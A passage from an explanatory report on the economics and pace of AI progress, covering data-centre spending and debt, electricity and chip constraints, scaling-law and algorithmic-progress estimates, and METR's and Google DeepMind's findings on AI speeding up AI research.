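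If the chips and servers in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus last five years and everything else lasts 25, the owner has to spend about $1.2 billion a year to keep it going, or 15% of its original $8.2 billion cost. A railway that lasts 50 years needs 2% a year. If investment stopped, most of the computing power from an AI boom would be obsolete within a decade, whereas the lines from Britain's railway mania, one of Perez's examples of a useful crash, stayed in service. The buildings and grid connections would last, but they make up only a third of the campus's cost.

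In 2026, however, old chips held their value surprisingly well. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which opened in 2024, and part of its successor. Demand exceeded supply, so companies were willing to pay for any chips they could get. If supply caught up, owners of old chips would have to cut their prices, since old chips use more electricity for the same work.

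### What the spending suggests about expected progress

Companies that spend this much presumably expect a return. Wachter and Wachter use this idea to work out how much more productive the five companies must think AI will become. A company keeps adding capital until the return on the last dollar just covers its cost. In their model this happens when

*α* × (*z* / *K*)^(1−*α*) = *r* + *δ*

*K* is the stock of AI capital, *z* is the productivity of the AI sector and *α* is capital's share of output. The right-hand side contains the return that investors require, *r*, and the share of the capital's value that wears out each year, *δ*. If the right-hand side stays constant, the ratio of *z* to *K* must too, so a company will want twice as much capital only if productivity doubles.

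They estimate that investment will rise from $155 billion in 2022 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify that. This is smaller than the sevenfold rise in investment because companies that are catching up have to buy all the additional capital as well as replace what wears out.

A single jump of that size would add a total of about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose an even chance of another equally large jump in each of two years, which gives a range of 5 to 58 points. For comparison, they cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on the tasks AI could take over, that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 points over ten years.

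The method shows at most what companies believe, and investors in many earlier booms turned out to be wrong. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since none of the five companies has given formal guidance for that year. The method also assumes that each company invests because it expects AI to be productive, but a company may be investing mainly to keep rivals from winning.

Rungcharoenkitkul models the boom as such a race in *The AI investment race* (2026). In his model, a few winners take most of the revenue, so part of what each company gains from investing comes at its rivals' expense. Hsiao (2026), in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, reports Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate that companies build about 50% more than would be efficient.

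A simpler textbook contest shows why. Five equal companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each will spend $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion, even though they could have split the same market by spending far less. Anyone who inferred the market's value from the spending without allowing for the competition would overestimate it.

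Competition between companies makes their spending on AI weaker evidence that the investment will pay off. But even excess investment buys chips, so a race could speed up technical progress while most of the companies in it lose money.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, almost 2% of the world's total, including 224 in the US (cited in Világgazdaság's *Valóban szárnyal az amerikai gazdaság, vagy csak az AI-beruházások hajtják a növekedést?*, 2026). The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, including 430 in the US. That is growth of about 14% a year, far below the growth in computing power.

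Better chips make up part of the difference. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year in 2024 and 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate but AI's electricity supply grew only 14% a year, AI's computing power would grow about 50% a year. It can grow faster than that for a time if AI takes a larger share of data centres' electricity.

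Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is hard to reconcile with the agency's. His 183 gigawatts, running at full power all year, would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what the agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030. His figure is for 2032, and data centres don't always run at full power, but those two facts can't explain such a large gap. Either the agency's forecast is much too low or companies will finish many of these projects late, if at all.

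Grid connections are one cause of delay. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, approved a reform meant to cut the wait for a connection from several years to about 90 days. The think tank AEI points out that the regulator can't speed up permits for transmission lines or build new power stations. Even with faster connections, data centres could therefore still be short of electricity.

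### Chips, memory and training data

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with them. The Federal Reserve (2026) says this high-bandwidth memory is starting to become a constraint as models grow. Two of the three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory. Memory factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in orders mostly raises prices at first.

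Carollo and colleagues find that prices for memory chips and other data centre supplies have risen enough to add to US inflation. Part of the increase in AI investment therefore pays for higher prices rather than more equipment. If spending doubles while equipment prices rise by a quarter, companies get only 60% more equipment. High prices also encourage suppliers to expand, so a shortage of memory is more likely to slow growth for a few years than to stop it.

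Training data are limited in another way, because building more factories can't increase the amount of text people have already written. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the public internet held about 300 trillion usable tokens (pieces of words) of human writing. If past trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The shortage of good data has mattered less since reasoning models arrived, because developers can generate new mathematics and programming problems for reinforcement learning almost without end. This helps less with skills where a computer can't check the work, so the shortage is more likely to slow progress in some abilities than to stop it in all of them.

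### Cash flow and debt

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of their profits. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were each spending more cash on capital projects than their operations brought in. This was a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company. Of the five hyperscalers, only Microsoft still took in more than it spent.

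The companies are borrowing and selling shares to cover the difference. Denar.mk cites an estimate by the bank Barclays that the five companies and SpaceX would issue $285 billion of bonds in 2026, up from about $109 billion in 2025. The companies also get other investors to own data centre buildings. Meta sold an 80% stake in Hyperion, a data centre project of about two gigawatts, and many such projects borrow 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power equipment. This debt doesn't always appear in the technology companies' accounts.

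Outside money lets AI investment grow beyond what profits could support, but it also lets lenders stop that growth. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private funds charge AI companies about 6 percentage points above the standard interest rate, almost the same as they charge other borrowers. Share prices, however, imply that AI companies will earn exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the rewards. But both could be right, because lenders do not share in exceptional profits. A company could have an average risk of default and still be worth a great deal to shareholders.

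Warnings from central banks grew stronger during 2026. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to financial stability moderate. In June, the BIS compared the AI boom with the canal and railway manias in its annual report, according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Rungcharoenkitkul argued in July that the more capacity companies build, the more productive AI has to become to justify it, so a larger boom is more likely to disappoint. The Bank of England has also warned about the growing use of debt to pay for AI.

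The companies' ability to keep borrowing depends on revenue. On 12 November, the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and estimated that it needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Understanding AI puts revenue at $345 billion a year for October, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. If revenue kept growing at that pace, it would pass $2 trillion in 15 months and $3 trillion in 18. If it only doubled each year, reaching that range would take two and a half to three years.

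The recent evidence on revenue is mixed. In data from the payments company Ramp, the share of American businesses that pay Anthropic has barely risen since July, and the share that pay OpenAI has been level since mid-2025. But in the third quarter of 2026, customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier spent about ten times as much as they had then. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion.

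### When growth in computing power would slow

Even with willing lenders, the fastest growth can't last long, because OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's total and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the total.

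For fourfold annual growth to continue after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling would bring the yearly cost to $8 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Investment analysts seem to expect spending to level off much sooner. According to Denar.mk, their forecasts for the five hyperscalers add up to almost $4 trillion over the four years to 2029. Subtracting Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves a little under $1.1 trillion a year for 2028 and 2029, about the same as in 2027. Analysts' forecasts have been unreliable so far, and the four-year total had risen by more than $300 billion in the previous month.

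Total computing power would keep growing for years after spending levelled off. Suppose sales of new computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. If nobody retires any chips, total computing power grows 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third, and the growth rate then falls gradually towards 30%. Retiring old chips would lower the growth rate faster.

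## Experiments on what extra computing power and better methods contribute

If growth in computing power slows, the effect on AI's progress will depend on how much of that progress comes from computing power rather than better methods. Released models are poor evidence because developers usually raise their computing budgets and improve their methods at the same time. Researchers can separate the two effects by training their own models and changing one thing at a time, but they can afford to do this only with models far smaller than commercial ones.

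### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and its compute grow, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues produced the standard version of the curve in 2022 from more than 400 training runs. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula is

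*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*L* is the prediction error, calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the minimum error that any model must have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

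Hoffmann's team published inaccurate constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team's software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and rounding made matters worse. The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

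The revised constants imply that developers should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's team had found by two other methods. The original constants implied about 70.

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a tenfold increase in compute allows both the model and its training data to grow about 3.2-fold. Starting from a model with a billion parameters, the corrected formula gives:

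| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Error above the floor | Total error | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.71 | 2.53 | 8% |
| 10 | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 0.47 | 2.29 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.31 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.21 | 2.03 | 13% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the error above the floor. The first lowers the error by 0.24, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.11, although the third takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first. The curve has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production.

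Steady percentage gains on such a curve require exponentially growing inputs. Halving the error above the floor takes about 50 times as much compute. The training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that pace each halving takes about two and a half years. A developer that instead added the same amount of compute every year would remove 12% of the remaining error in the first year and less than 2% in the tenth.

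### From prediction error to abilities

A fall in total error from 2.53 to 2.29 can matter more than its size suggests, because the error is an average over every token and most tokens have little bearing on whether an answer is right. Small improvements also compound over long tasks. If any mistake makes the whole task fail, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes 61%.

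Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and found that ten times as much training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

The relationship also differs between skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models also fit later ones. In mathematics, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so better methods must have contributed more there.

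Time horizons respond more strongly to extra training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains shrank somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

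### Estimating progress in methods

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law with a time trend and credited better methods with any improvement that the size of the models and their training data did not explain. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3), which means that methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year.

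*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in much the same way, by subtracting the growth that labour and capital explain. Any error in estimating what the inputs contribute ends up in the remainder.

This could be a serious problem for the AI estimates, because developers with more data may also have better or worse methods than their rivals. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared the benefit of extra data estimated from released models with the benefit measured in controlled experiments. His first-pass calculation suggests that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high. Taken literally, that would reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to about 12%.

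Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a median of 16-fold, a weighted average of 60-fold and an overall guess of 20-fold. These estimates rely heavily on how quickly other models match an existing capability with less compute.

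Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation doesn't advance the frontier.

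Distillation also makes it hard to tell whether different estimates confirm one another. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models about threefold each year, which is close to the 2024 estimate for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as agreement and combines the two kinds of evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is misleading because distillation explains most of the fall in running costs.

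### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, replaced individual components with older versions and measured how much extra compute each older version needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. When the researchers combined the changes, the total gain was 7.9-fold, well short of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

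These savings could not explain the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 estimate implied for the whole period. Gundlach and his co-authors therefore tested whether gains grow with the size of the training run. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a summary of it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to training runs of typical 2017 size gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage.

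For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from better methods of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from increasing model size and data equally, as Hoffmann recommended, instead of increasing model size faster, as Kaplan had. Together the two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

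A developer can therefore keep measuring algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose it trains the same type of transformer every year with more compute. The model seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but its efficiency doesn't change when compared with an ordinary transformer.

The result depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extends their curve more than 100,000-fold. LSTMs might also have done better at large scale with better tuning, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found almost no change in the exponents of the scaling law in their 231 models. The experiments are more direct evidence that gains can depend on scale, but they don't firmly establish the 88% share, especially for methods developed since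 2023.

### The contribution of better data

Gundlach's team did not test improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested them in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models with different combinations of designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations per run, the newest data raised efficiency 12-fold and the newest design raised it 3.7-fold. Using both raised it only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two gains overlapped.

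Small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text, because they can't absorb as much. Patel and Han also point out that many design changes were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a small experiment. Most of the datasets were selections from the same collection of web pages, and further gains from that source will get harder.

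| Source | Evidence | Estimated yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 methods | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs extended to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Released models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons and training compute | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
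| Epoch AI | Best guess from the literature | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Models catching up with earlier ones | 20-fold (2 to 200) |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They find that shared algorithmic progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, but that the compute of the top model in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold.

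That comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. At fivefold a year, frontier training compute would have grown only about 14-fold over the same period. Given the 7.5-fold gain from better methods, compute would then account for a little over half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The study is better evidence that compute matters a great deal than that it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

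### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling laws for training on text don't cover the methods that developers have relied on most since late 2024. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to extra compute. Giving a model 100 times as much compute to reason with typically raised its score on difficult mathematics problems from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. One reason for the lower return is that a model training on text gets feedback on every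 token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets any.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training at first because developers had spent so little on it. If it uses 1% as much compute as the original training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as the original training, another tenfold increase makes the whole process 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 was using equal amounts of compute for the two in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before scaling up reinforcement learning stopped being cheap.

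Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a few points read off unlabelled charts are weak evidence, and that better methods can get more out of the same compute. Models also learn to reason in fewer tokens. o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Frontier models have kept improving since Ord wrote, but this doesn't refute him, because he allowed for further growth in reinforcement learning and developers have also improved their base models.

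Controlled experiments support parts of both arguments. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods using more than 400,000 processor-hours. Success rates followed S-curves as compute grew, and different methods levelled off at different ceilings. Calculating the model's final output more precisely raised one ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. The researchers accurately predicted the second half of their longest run from the first half.

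A single run can therefore level off while the field keeps improving by finding methods with higher ceilings. But the slowdown may be hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the early part of two runs, an S-curve and one that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The curves were almost indistinguishable at first. With nearly twice the compute, the run trained on mathematics followed the steadily rising curve, but the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

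How much reinforcement learning improves a model also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models that were better at predicting human moves before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it, and longer training on human games made later reinforcement learning more productive. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

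Reinforcement learning made the chess models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Much of the gain therefore came from making existing abilities more reliable, although on hard puzzles the models also found correct moves they had almost never tried before. Shen and colleagues saw a similar link between earlier training and later returns in a language model trained on mathematics.

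### The effect of slower growth in computing power

Whitfill and colleagues combine the direct effect of larger training runs with the effect of the experiments that lead to better methods. Their model uses the research-effort equation, with experimental compute in place of researchers, and assumes that experiments and final training runs grow at the same rate. In the long run this gives

growth rate of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

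Here *γ* is the direct effect of training compute, about 0.45, and *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort, about 0.95 according to an estimate for OpenAI. If compute quadruples each year, the formula implies that the time horizon grows 3.4-fold each year, close to METR's original trend. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and his co-authors based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute keeps growing quickly until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones face longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

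Counting researchers as well as compute changes the projected slowdown only slightly. If compute growth halved and staff kept growing at OpenAI's recent rate, growth in the time horizon would fall by 45% instead of 50%. If the weaker gains among the largest models reflect a general pattern, however, a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The dates are already outdated because time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, not every seven. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, which is evidence against a strictly proportional link between compute and time horizons. One possible explanation is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, where a small amount produced large gains. In that case, the faster trend could fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget. The model also assumes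 that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute.

### How much improvement would survive if spending stopped growing

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and that chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year. If developers kept their spending constant, compute for each training run could still grow 49% a year. The effect on AI progress would then depend on how fast methods improve and whether improving them requires larger training runs.

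The table calculates how much of the present growth in effective compute would remain under different assumptions, on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumption about methods | Share of growth that would remain |
|---|---|
| They improve 10-fold a year whatever happens to compute | 68% |
| They improve 3-fold a year whatever happens to compute | 54% |
| They improve 1.57-fold a year whatever happens to compute | 40% |
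| They improve 3-fold a year, but 88% of this depends on growing compute | 28% |
| All of their improvement is proportional to growth in compute | 24% |

In the last case, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would eventually take about 17 months to double.

Past experiments could overestimate how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing, because developers could also adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that they may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do.

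The experiments are also too small to narrow the range much. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of the roughly 10²⁵ that Ord cites for the original training of recent frontier models.

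## Evidence from inside AI laboratories

The companies that build frontier models run the largest AI experiments, and outsiders rarely see the results. The companies also use their own models for part of this research. If those models are speeding up AI progress, forecasts that count only people and chips as research effort will be too low.

Earlier technologies also contributed to their own improvement. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind. AI could take over far more of the research than earlier technologies did, because models can write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. Most of the evidence on whether this has sped up progress comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it is mixed.

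### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, the efficiency of methods, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released.

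METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI estimates that the best public models had already started improving faster around March 2024, so this would be a second speed-up.

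Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

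METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, which makes the result more surprising than a factor of 1.9 might suggest. Suppose that training compute had been growing fivefold a year and methods had been getting three times as efficient each year, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. Suppose also that the index rises by the same number of points each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, methods would have to become about 34 times as efficient each year. The true figure could be much lower if newer kinds of training raise benchmark scores more than effective compute would predict, but methods must still have changed greatly if the measurement is right.

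METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If that figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff said they used AI mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

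### How reliable the estimate is

METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Different ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

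The 1.9 figure is a ratio, so it depends on the baseline. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, in which case its recent progress may simply have been catching up. If a more typical rate for that period would have been a third higher, the same recent progress would give a factor of 1.4.

The estimate also applies only to tasks with clear criteria for success, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of the index's benchmarks. METR also sees possible errors in the other direction. Some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary.

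Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

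METR's independence is good but imperfect. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

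However, METR had not expected this result. Its staff thought a marked speed-up was unlikely without a remarkable increase in some input, because progress had depended on increasing compute, and research had diminishing returns. Most of the people who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the data, although they still disagree with each other. This makes the report better evidence than one that confirmed what its writers already believed.

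Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast, but its behaviour in August doesn't fit that motive well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report described the research speed-up from AI as less than twofold, while a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report had understated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's own early warning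 threshold for automated research.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to using more compute and investing more.

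In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered, or using the term loosely. Some people call any use of AI in AI research recursive self-improvement, while others use the term only for research that needs no people.

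Both statements can also be true of the same models. Steady improvement usually takes growing research effort, and AI could supply much of the increase a company needs to keep its index rising at the old rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. A steady index shows that AI has not pushed progress above its trend, but it does not show what would have happened without AI.

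The difference between the two companies is harder to explain. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or its unreleased models may be better at such work. Part of the gap may come from Anthropic's slow start, which would make the same recent pace look like a larger speed-up. Each company also uses its own index, so equal progress could produce different trends. The factor of 1.4 for all developers lies between the two companies' results. Google DeepMind's statement has had less outside scrutiny than Anthropic's data. A modest speed-up across the industry, with a larger one at Anthropic, is therefore more likely than either company being typical.

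### Code output and staff estimates

Figures from AI companies' staff suggest a much larger effect than the indices do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools spread. Merging code means adding it to the company's shared code, usually after review. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, and notes that nobody outside the company has audited these figures.

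Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers, provided that each line is as useful as before. His reasoning depends on how well code can replace other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the researcher's output, including the amount of code. An eightfold rise would therefore mean that researchers had found uses for extra code that reduced their need for other work, or that much of the code was padding.

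Under a common assumption in economics, which lies between fixed proportions and perfect replacement, output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of working time. That gives a 2.8-fold gain if coding took half the time, twofold if it took a third, and 1.5-fold if it took a fifth. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on Kwa's post said that AI had made it easier to try out product ideas in code, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before. Code output can therefore rise much more than useful results do.

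Staff estimates of their own productivity have risen even faster than code output. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees.

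| Measure | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|
| METR's developer trial, early 2025 | tasks took 19% longer |
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview, 2026 | about 4 times as productive |
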